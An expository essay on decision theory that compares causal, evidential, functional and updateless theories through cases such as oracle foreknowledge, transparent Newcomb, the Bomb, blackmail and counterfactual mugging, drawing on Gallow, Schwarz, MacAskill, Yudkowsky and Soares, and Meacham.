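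A causal theorist can object that Price has changed the meaning of "cause" without showing what anyone should do. Price lets them keep the ordinary meaning, but then asks why causation in that sense should guide choices when it conflicts with evidence. Lewis similarly told defenders of rival theories of chance not to call something "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain credence. Price's challenge is fair, but the usual answer, that an act matters because of what it would bring about, is as plausible to a two-boxer as Price's principle is to a one-boxer. The comparison with chance doesn't settle which of them is right.

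### Which problems are new

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bales and Gallow both think CDT can accommodate foreknowledge without Price's blend. Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT because some of the supposed problems aren't problems, some (such as Foreknown Loss) are problems for theories of supposition, and some are old problems for CDT in a new form.

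Gallow gives an example of a case that isn't a problem. There are two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and an oracle says that the present you put it on will contain the toy. If you want the toy, should you put the sticker on your own present?

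The answer is yes under Christopher Hitchcock's rule, because the agent first supposes the act and then accounts for the evidence. Assume that before hearing the oracle you thought all four combinations of toy and sticker equally likely.

- Hitchcock: suppose the sticker is on your present, which leaves a 50% chance that it contains the toy. Then add the oracle's news, which raises this to 100%.
- CDT: start with the oracle's news, which leaves a 50% chance that your present contains the toy. Then suppose that you put the sticker on it. The contents stay the same, so the chance is still 50%.

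On CDT, it doesn't matter where you put the sticker. Gallow defends this by imagining that your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own present. You look inside her present and see that she already has the toy, so her $90 would buy her nothing. The same would be true if she had the coal. This should persuade two-boxers, who make the same argument about the boxes. Price would instead say that placing the sticker causes the toy to have been in that present.

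The sticker example also counts against Meek and Glymour's proposal that EDT and CDT disagree only about the nature of choice. On their view, EDT can give the same advice as CDT if agents treat their choices as interventions, free of the usual causes. But even an uncaused decision to put the sticker on your present would be evidence that the toy is inside, so the theories still disagree. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* likewise argues that the theory behind causal graphs doesn't entitle an agent with foreknowledge to treat interventions as evidence only about their effects.

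### News about something the agent can influence

An old problem recurs when the act influences the foretold event. A pauper has to fight in a battle tomorrow and can spend their life savings on armour. The chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without it. An oracle says that the pauper will survive. Gallow values survival at 10 and keeping the savings at 1, so surviving without buying armour is worth 11. Let *c* now be the pauper's credence that they will buy the armour.

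| How the pauper supposes each act | Buy armour | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Hold survival fixed | 10 | 11 |
| Use only the chances | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |
| Use the foretold result for the act they will do, and the chances for the other | 9 + *c* | 11 − 9*c* |

Gallow uses the last row. Survival isn't causally independent of the armour, so the pauper can't hold it fixed, but Strong Centering still applies to whichever act the pauper performs. Buying is better than not buying if *c* is above 0.2, and worse if *c* is below 0.2. A pauper who buys the armour should think it probably saved them, while one who doesn't should think they never needed it.

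The opposite happens with two biased coins. A black coin has a two-thirds chance of heads, and a white coin has a two-thirds chance of tails. Flipping the black coin wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails, while flipping the white coin pays nothing either way. The oracle says that the coin the agent flips will land tails. If *b* is now the agent's credence that they will flip the black coin, the expected value of flipping it is −90*b* + 30(1 − *b*) = 30 − 120*b*. CDT recommends the white coin if *b* is above one quarter and the black coin if *b* is below it. An agent who flips the white coin has learned only how the white coin lands, so the black coin would still have been a good bet.

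CDT's advice already depended on the agent's expectations when Carl chose between Damascus and Aleppo, where there was no oracle. Gallow thinks this dependence is a fault in CDT, but not one limited to cases of foreknowledge. Bales defends CDT by showing that, whatever the pauper expects to do, it can give either verdict about the armour, depending on the rule for supposition. Gallow replies that Bales's rules violate either Strong Centering or causal independence, and so give bad advice about one of the coin bets.

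Reuben Stern thinks the agent should hold foreknowledge fixed even when the act influences what the oracle foretold. In Stern's example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that a future test will find the agent's lungs black. Stern recommends smoking, since the lungs will be black anyway. Gallow adds to the example that nothing except smoking is likely to blacken the agent's lungs. In that case, an agent who smokes and gets cancer would have lived by not smoking. Gallow also imagines an agent who can take $1 or $100 and learns from an oracle that they will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If the agent holds that fixed, taking $1 looks as good as taking $100.

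An irrational choice is still irrational if the agent knows in advance that they will make it. If an oracle says that an agent choosing between $1 and $100 will take the $1, Gallow still recommends taking the $100. As the agent forms the intention to take the $100, they should become less confident that the oracle was right or that they remember its words correctly. Because deliberation can undermine foreknowledge in this way, the agent shouldn't take such predictions for granted when evaluating each act.

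In Sandgren and Williamson's Selective CDT, an agent ignores outcomes that would break the laws of nature. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether the agent should also ignore outcomes that an oracle has ruled out, though they suggest that an agent who hears they will die in tomorrow's battle might ignore outcomes where they survive. Ignoring the ruled-out outcome works well in Foreknown Loss, where it removes the $100 win and leaves the $50 loss.

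Letting an oracle exclude any outcome works badly for the pauper. If the oracle foretells survival, buying armour is worth 10 and not buying it 11; if it foretells death, the values are 0 and 1. The pauper would refuse the armour whatever the oracle said, and so might as well refuse it without listening, even though armour raises the chance of survival from 10% to 90%. This seems a good reason to let an oracle exclude only outcomes that depend on something the agent can't influence, such as how the fair coin lands.

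## Choosing when both boxes are transparent

In the Transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only the second. Such forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

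CDT and EDT disagreed about the opaque box because the agent's choice was evidence of what was inside. An agent who has seen the million can learn nothing more about the contents by choosing. Under both theories, the agent first takes account of the observation, which gives the empty box a weight of zero in both rows:

- One box: 1 × 1,000,000 + 0 × 0 = 1,000,000
- Two boxes: 1 × 1,001,000 + 0 × 1,000 = 1,001,000

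So both theories recommend taking both boxes. They also recommend taking both if the second box is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing. A good predictor can foresee this, so people who follow either theory nearly always find the second box empty.

### What functional decision theory compares

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should take the million and leave the $1,000. Under FDT, a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function, whose inputs include what the agent has observed. In slightly simplified notation, CDT and FDT are:

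- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), x)
- FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(F(x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and F(x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure for that observation. CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets F(x) and everything that depends on it, including a good forecast of it. CDT uses the observation to exclude every world where the agent sees something else, while FDT uses it only to determine which output the agent is choosing.

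Suppose *q* is the agent's credence that they would take both boxes if they saw an empty one. FDT compares two possible responses to a full box:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10*q*
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990*q*

If *q* is 1, these come to 990,010 and 11,000. The second line puts most of its weight on worlds where the box is empty, although the agent sees a full one. Fiona, the functional decision theorist in the paper, reasons that if her procedure responded to a full box by taking both, the predictor would probably have shown her an empty box.

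Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent-box problem to one from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. Once there, the agent is safe and gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. A driver who expects this leaves the agent in the desert. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000, paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in its box. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told. A causal theorist can instead explain it by saying that people who care about keeping their word, or about repaying a rescuer, get something they value by paying the driver but nothing by leaving $1,000 in a box.

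Another argument for FDT starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidential theorist who couldn't see into the box would take it alone and expect $990,000. One who can see into it takes both boxes and averages about $11,000 against the same predictor, so an evidential theorist would pay not to see inside.

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) argue that FDT agents get richer. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz replies, much as causal theorists do about the opaque box, that people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than if they had taken only the second, whether it is full or empty. Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should care how often it will see a full box, but doesn't think this shows which choice is right for a person who has already seen the money.

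### A full box that a two-boxer could never see

Suppose the predictor is infallible. It fills the second box if and only if the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing that box full. An agent who would take both boxes can therefore never see a full one, and an agent who does see one will leave the $1,000. Yet nothing seems to prevent that agent from taking the $1,000 too.

With opaque boxes, deleting the impossible outcomes left $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two. Here the agent sees that the $1,000,000 box is full, which rules out both outcomes where it is empty, and the predictor's infallibility rules out getting $1,001,000. Only one-boxing for $1,000,000 remains, so the agent has nothing to compare it with. CDT still compares two options because it holds the contents fixed and values two-boxing at $1,001,000, an amount the agent is certain they will not get.

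EDT has difficulty with this case because the agent has zero credence in taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT so that the agent doesn't consider such acts, so it recommends one-boxing by default. Schwarz objects that many philosophers allow probabilities conditional on events with zero credence, and he sees no reason to rank an act with a defined value above one without. But to suppose that they take both boxes, the agent must give up something they were certain of. If they give up the predictor's infallibility, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. If they instead give up the observation that the box is full, as an agent who follows FDT does, it is worth $1,000.

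A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that if the predictor is infallible, the story of a causal theorist who sees the million is contradictory, and that a contradiction can support either recommendation. Schwarz replies that the predictors in the post are all fallible, so a causal theorist could see the million, though rarely.

A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) also defends FDT. A decision procedure has a response to every possible observation, including ones that never occur, and a predictor can work out that response without showing anyone a full box. So it makes sense to ask how a two-boxer would respond to a full box, even if they will never see one. The commenter concludes that a description of an agent looking at a full box may describe something unreal, depending on what the agent decides. Someone else in the discussion objects that whatever is happening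 to an agent is real by definition.

The point about procedures explains how a predictor could be infallible, but it is less helpful to the person looking at the money. Schwarz replies to a similar argument about blackmail that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could change that.

### The bomb

If the predictor is fallible, the rare case of a wrong prediction can happen, and MacAskill gives an extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right and put nothing there if it chose Left. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. The agent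 is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

One commenter points out that MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees no bomb, an agent can plan to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The simulation then chooses Left, and FDT sensibly advises anyone unlucky enough to find a bomb to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

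In that version, let D be how bad burning to death is, measured in dollars. FDT compares two responses to the sight of a bomb:

- Take Left: an average loss of D ÷ 10²⁴
- Take Right: an average loss of almost exactly $100

By FDT's calculation, taking Left is better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶, so FDT recommends that the agent take the bomb to save $100. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

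MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this requirement, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. MacAskill says a similar principle for near certainty would work just as well if someone objects that nobody should be completely certain of anything they see.

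Defenders of FDT accept its recommendation to take Left. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that people who would take Left almost never meet the bomb. It quotes a comparison that likens criticizing the choice to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it, even though flying was reasonable given what they knew. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. Demski thinks a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to face it, and that an agent should respond in the way that has the highest expected utility under that account's probabilities. In Bomb, those probabilities make the explosion extraordinarily unlikely.

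MacAskill suggests that this standard gives silly advice about choosing a sandwich. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado is still better by your earlier probabilities, so the standard seems to recommend it. Demski replies that the standard applies to responses to information, and "if you turn out to like hummus, choose hummus" was a better plan from the start than "choose avocado whatever you learn". Agents who follow FDT can therefore use what they learn, and FDT departs from the usual advice only when their response to some information affects how likely they are to receive it.

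The reply about sandwiches works, but the plane and the gambler are weaker comparisons. The passengers boarded before they knew about the crash, and the gambler placed the bet before the dice fell. The agent in Bomb sees the explosive before choosing and has never agreed to any bet. The odds show that it is good to be someone who would take Left, and a causal theorist can accept this. MacAskill would evaluate characters and acts separately, so the best character can produce the wrong act. Demski needs the further claim that an act is right if it belongs to the plan that looked best before the observation. This is the idea behind updateless decision theory (UDT).

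Schwarz describes a blackmail case. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the demand has arrived.

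The blackmailer's error rate also matters. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost the agent $1,000,000, but targets only people who seem likely to pay. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded. Fiona therefore refuses, even when she holds the letter and knows the blackmailer misjudged her. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays.

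Refusing looks good under FDT because of worlds where no demand arrives, so the agent has nothing to refuse. Schwarz concludes that FDT can't be a version of CDT with unusual counterfactuals, since "if the agent refused, the agent would refuse" is trivially true. FDT also isn't one of Elga's suppositional theories, in which supposing an act always gives that act a probability of 1.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but questions whether FDT is the better design. Someone who wants to build an agent that resists blackmail could give it a sense of pride, so that it would rather be ruined than submit. CDT would then recommend refusing. Schwarz also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse. You are deciding whether to have a child, and having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed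 FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. A causal theorist in the same position doesn't have the child and has a much better life.

### Supposing that a function gives a different output

At least one of the two responses Fiona compares is one that her decision function doesn't give. Supposing that the function gives it therefore seems to involve a counterpossible, as it did for the twin programs. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

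When an agent uses CDT to evaluate an option, it supposes only that its physical act is different. A slightly different event in the brain could make a person act differently, and a hardware fault could do the same to a computer program. Either event might break a law of nature, but not a law of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares still think CDT requires the agent to imagine something impossible, in which its body does one thing while the decision function controlling it outputs another. Schwarz denies that causal theorists have to imagine this, because when you ask what would happen if you took one box, you can imagine that your decision-making led you to take one box.

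Schwarz has several worries about supposing a mathematical falsehood:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents suppose falsehoods as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, then a different output would make the box both full and empty.
- Credences under such a supposition may not obey the rules of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false.
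- A function has outputs for many problems. If it gave a different output for one, it isn't clear whether its outputs for the others would stay the same.

MacAskill adds that if a truth of arithmetic were false, the laws of physics would presumably be different too, and the nearest such world might contain no atoms, and so no money. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. They also think FDT needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change. The example of mathematicians shows that people can reason usefully about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know, but supposing the opposite of something already proved is harder, because the supposition contradicts the proof.

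Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, accepts CDT but argues that FDT's problem with counterpossibles is smaller than it looks. Kocurek writes FDT as:

EU(a) = Σ P(s ‖ the agent's procedure selects a) × V(a, s)

Here s is a state, V(a, s) is the value of act a in that state, and ‖ means that the agent's credences are imaged on what follows it. "The agent's procedure" is ambiguous in the same way as "the mayor" in "the mayor might have been a different person". That sentence is false if it means that the person who is mayor could have been someone else, but true if it means that someone else could have won the election. Similarly, the function that the agent actually uses could not have given a different output, but the agent could have used a different function. If "the agent's procedure" means whatever procedure the agent has in the world under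 consideration, the supposition is an ordinary possibility.

Schwarz had already asked why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't simply have agents suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. Kocurek argues that this reading gives the verdicts FDT's defenders want in Newcomb's problem. If you had used a procedure that selects two boxes, the predictor would have studied that procedure and left the opaque box empty. The reading also works for most people, who don't know which function describes their decision-making and so have no reason to hold one fixed.

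Kocurek's reading may be less helpful with two distant programs that run the same code, because if one had run different code, the other might still have run the original. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a related problem for a theory on which agents ask how they would do with a different function. They argue that to keep the forecast matched to the act, the agent would have to imagine everyone who predicts the actual function making predictions as if that function behaved like the new one. This brings back the counterpossible. Whether Kocurek's reading avoids it therefore seems to depend on how the predictor or twin is connected to the agent.

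The impossibility also returns for an agent who is certain that they would have the same procedure whatever option the procedure selects. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. A person might meet it after years of therapy or a thorough brain scan, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended. An artificial agent might meet it by reading its own source code.

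For such agents, Kocurek tries to show that credences under an impossible supposition can still be coherent. Suppose an agent imagines that some claim A is both true and false. Their credences in "A" and "not A" should, it seems, both be 1, but the rules of probability require them to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" can have two meanings here. The rules use the theorist's "not", which makes "not A" true exactly when "A" isn't true. The agent's own "not" may work differently under the supposition, so the agent can be certain of both "A" and their own "not A" while giving zero credence to the theorist's "not A".

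On this approach, supposing something impossible means considering a different interpretation of the words that express it. Someone can similarly judge that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets, by using "planet" in an older sense. An agent can assess a counterpossible by looking for interpretations that make its "if" clause true and checking whether the rest is true under them. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and which ones are depends on context. The approach addresses the worry about incoherent credences better than the question an FDT agent needs to settle. In the termite case, the forecast might be different under some interpretations and the termites under others, and the agent still needs a reason to prefer the first kind.

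### Agents that know their own program

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic program in a deterministic environment, for which the problem is hard to avoid. A complete description of the program and its environment determines what the program will do, so every other act has probability zero and EDT's conditional probabilities given those acts are undefined. Adding a little randomness doesn't help much. If the agent takes the best act only when a cosmic ray disrupts its circuits, then taking that act is evidence of damage, and EDT may recommend a worse act.

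CDT has a different difficulty, because a full description of the machine includes its transistors but no single item labelled "the act". Soares and Fallenstein would instead change the program's logical output wherever it appears. This requires a way to recognise the program elsewhere. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* asks how an agent could do this if its opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or in a deliberately disguised form.

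MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different algorithms if the foreign symbols mean what ours do. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators depend on the same function, and the foreign one adds a step. This explains why their answers are correlated, but it doesn't provide a general test for which other systems depend on an agent's procedure.

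*Two Attempts* also tries a method that doesn't require the agent to find copies of itself. Given complete descriptions of the agent's program and its environment, the method goes through these steps:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For the best outcome, check each act for a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that if the program selects the act, that outcome follows.
3. Return the first act that has such a proof. If there is none, move to the next outcome and repeat.

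Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A program gets 3 if it alone defects, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. No sound proof shows that either act leads to 3, because the two choices always match. The search then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2 and returns "cooperate".

But the method can fail when it evaluates the choices of another program. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and the other program always selects Low. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't select Medium. Since anything follows from a false assumption, arithmetic also proves that if the program selects Medium, the outcome is 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best act.

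An agent that runs the search on itself avoids this mistake. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that the agent doesn't select some act. There would then also be a proof that selecting that act leads to the best outcome, so the search would return either that act or another act with a proof of the best outcome. Returning the first act would contradict the proof that the agent doesn't select it. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there are no such proofs to mislead it.

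Even this version defines a good choice without being a program anyone could run, because it has to determine whether proofs of any length exist. It also needs proofs that an act leads to a definite outcome, which are often unavailable when outcomes depend on chance. A version for uncertain outcomes would calculate each act's expected utility given that the agent's program selects it. But that condition is mathematically false, and so has probability zero, for every act the program doesn't select.

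## Counterfactual mugging and the branch that did not happen

People who would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box usually see one, so their policy makes them money in the situation where they follow it. Vladimir Nesov's online post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where following the best policy only costs the agent money. A predictor who is never wrong and never lies has tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. The agent had never heard of the game, will never meet the predictor again, and knows that paying will have no other effects.

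| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| An agent who would pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| An agent who would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

In the bomb case, agents who would take the box with the bomb almost never find a bomb in it. No agent can avoid the request for $100 in that way, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is. The policy affects only what happens on heads.

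Before the toss, a policy of paying looks very good:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

### Committing before the toss

An agent who hears about the game early enough can make a binding commitment. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if they refuse the predictor. The agent would then lose $100 by paying on tails and $1,000 by refusing, so CDT recommends paying. A predictor who foresees this will pay out on heads. CDT therefore recommends signing the contract, and paying up to $4,950 to be able to sign it.

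What counts as early enough depends on when the predictor gets its information. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, supposes that the predictor copies the agent at some moment and works out what the copy would do. CDT and EDT then give different advice at one of three times.

| When the agent decides | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Commit to paying | Commit to paying |
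| After the copying, before seeing the coin | Don't commit | Commit to paying |
| After seeing tails | Refuse | Refuse |

Let *p* be the agent's credence that the copy would pay. Under CDT, committing after the copying is worth 5,000*p* − 50 and not committing is worth 5,000*p*, so CDT no longer recommends committing, which would cost $50 on average. Under EDT, committing is still worth $4,950, assuming the agent treats their own decision as evidence of what the copy would do.

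Paying the $100 has no causal effect on the heads branch, because it changes neither the coin nor the predictor's forecast. The agent's earlier character causes both the forecast and the decision. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can consistently favour committing to pay while the commitment can still influence the forecast, and stop favouring payment once it no longer can.

The same limit applies to agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that follows CDT and a blackmailer who has obtained its original code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but will release it only if the code shows that the program would pay. Before the blackmailer decides, the program can commit to refusing. It reasons that its commitment can't influence the version the blackmailer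 is studying. If it is sure that this version would not commit, it expects the demand whether or not it commits, and would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would spend $49 million to avoid making the commitment. They consider this a serious fault in CDT, because if the program did commit, the version under study would have committed too, and the blackmailer would not have released the virus.

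### If both branches were real

On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the predictor tossed a quantum coin, someone very like the agent might really be collecting $10,000 in another branch. Nesov excludes this by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches.

Without that stipulation, someone would gain from a policy of paying. But the payment still could not affect the other branch, because the branches separated at the toss and are as cut off from each other as Lewis's possible worlds. So a causal theorist who cared equally about people in both branches would still refuse, since the person on heads has either received the money or not, and paying only makes the person on tails poorer.

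EDT's advice would depend on what the agent cares about. An agent who cares only about their own branch loses $100 by paying. An agent who cares equally about both branches can treat paying as evidence that their counterpart receives $10,000, and so values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. This agent learns which branch they are in by seeing the coin, but still counts the other branch.

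### Judging whole policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying even if only one branch is real. A policy assigns an act to each situation the agent might be in, and UDT tells the agent to follow the policy that looked best before any observation. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give a formula that in slightly different notation is:

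EU(π) = Σ P(π → o) × u(o)

Here π is a policy, o is an outcome, and u(o) is its utility. P(π → o) is the prior probability that o would occur if the agent followed π. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and does what it prescribes given what the agent has seen. In Nesov's case the totals are 4,950 for paying on tails and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays. FDT also recommends paying.

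The advice to pay depends on both comparing policies and using prior probabilities. If the agent compared policies after conditioning on tails, paying would be worth −100 and refusing 0. For this reason, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

Using the prior to evaluate single acts can also lead to a poor choice. Suppose someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects they would have taken $10 in that case, they get $10 by choosing $10 and nothing by choosing $20. Dai's first version of UDT evaluated single acts and could therefore recommend $10. A revised version compares complete policies and recommends choosing $20 however the coin lands.

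In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham reached a similar theory from a different puzzle, in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Taking any one piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others. Reasoning this way about each piece, she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take only finitely many.

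Some defenders of standard decision theory blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would have more options, and so would face a different decision. Her success in that decision doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she lacks those options. The same reply applies to a causal theorist who defends refusing to pay the predictor by pointing out that CDT would have recommended an early contract.

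Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act. In slightly simplified notation, it values a strategy S by:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

A strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The sum runs over possible worlds w, where iu(w) is the utility the agent initially assigned to w and ic(w : S) is their initial credence in w on the supposition that they follow S. Conditioning on S gives an evidential version of the theory, and imaging on S gives a causal one. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe following the best strategy as keeping the commitments the agent would have chosen to make when their life began. An agent who initially thought the coin equally likely to land either way would have wanted to commit to paying.

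The causal version may still refuse to pay in some cases. Meacham points out that a causal theorist who can bind themselves will still take both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor made its forecast before they were born. Binding can't influence such a forecast, so by the same reasoning the causal version would not pay a predictor who had studied the agent's parents. Dai's theory avoids this refusal if the agent supposes, as in FDT, that their decision procedure has a different output wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

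### Keeping to an earlier plan

The case for paying is that the agent learns nothing that their plan failed to anticipate. As in Demski's reply about the sandwiches, a plan can already include how to respond to news. An agent who would have planned to pay on tails but then refuses abandons the plan in the situation it was made for. CDT and EDT agents can foresee that they will abandon the plan, so they would spend money on contracts to prevent it, while UDT agents don't need such contracts.

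*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent problem that involves no strange request. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can choose to show it to a second player. That player, who can predict how she plays, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
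|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Alice has a low card and would save 25 cents by showing it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, then whenever she hides a card, others can infer that it is high. Hiding the low card costs her 25 cents to protect a high card she wasn't dealt. Most people would see some sense in this, because someone who reveals a secret whenever it is harmless can't keep harmful ones secret.

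A comment on Nesov's post offers a more everyday comparison. A lottery company brings its last two tickets to your door, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Most people in the discussion think you should. But the neighbour actually spent $100 on your behalf, and you will want his help again. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. The example seems persuasive mostly because of gratitude and friendship, which Nesov's case leaves out.

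The justification for refusing is simple. The coin landed tails, so nobody will get the $10,000, and paying would cost the agent $100 and actually benefit only the predictor. A person who refuses can agree that they would have signed a contract beforehand but point out that they didn't sign one. They can also argue, as one-boxers do, that people who choose as they do end up richer. Among people whom the predictor asks for $100, those who refuse always end up richer than those who pay. Payers do better only in an average that includes people whose coins landed heads.

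Meacham considers the related complaint that agents should do what seems reasonable by their current credences, not their initial ones. He replies that the complaint is circular if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends. He thinks his theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This is a fair answer to the complaint as stated, but it gives little support to paying the predictor, since many people find it intuitive to refuse.

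The loss can also be far greater than $100. In *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified version of UDT, Benja Fallenstein imagines a coin with a one in 1,000 chance of heads. The coin lands heads, and a predictor asks the agent to say "heads" or "tails". If the agent says "heads", the predictor will create a benevolent AI. If it says "tails", the predictor will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have created the AI only if it had predicted that the agent would say "tails" after heads. Before the flip, a policy of saying "tails" has a 99.9% chance of leading to the AI, and a policy of saying "heads" has a 0.1% chance. UDT therefore recommends saying "tails", even though the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that this answer will destroy the world.

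A commenter objects that this advice depends on what the agent values. An agent who doesn't care about worlds they don't inhabit will say "heads", even if they use UDT's formula. Fallenstein accepts this, because a decision theory isn't supposed to choose the agent's values. This concession lets someone who refuses to pay describe their view as a claim about values, because ceasing to care about a branch once an observation rules it out has the same effect on this decision as giving the branch no probability.

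Fallenstein resists that description for two reasons. He thinks he would still care about the real world if he were only a hypothetical version of himself whose choice influenced it. The two descriptions also stop being equivalent when a choice determines whether the agent exists, because the agent then has to assign a utility to worlds where they don't exist, and ordinary updating has no equivalent of this. Another commenter is less sure that UDT handles the case correctly, because it doesn't fit ordinary selfishness. If someone copies a selfish person, each copy will care more about itself, but two copies of a UDT agent will care equally about the first copy. The argument over paying therefore depends partly on whether a rational person's concerns may narrow as they learn which possibility is theirs.

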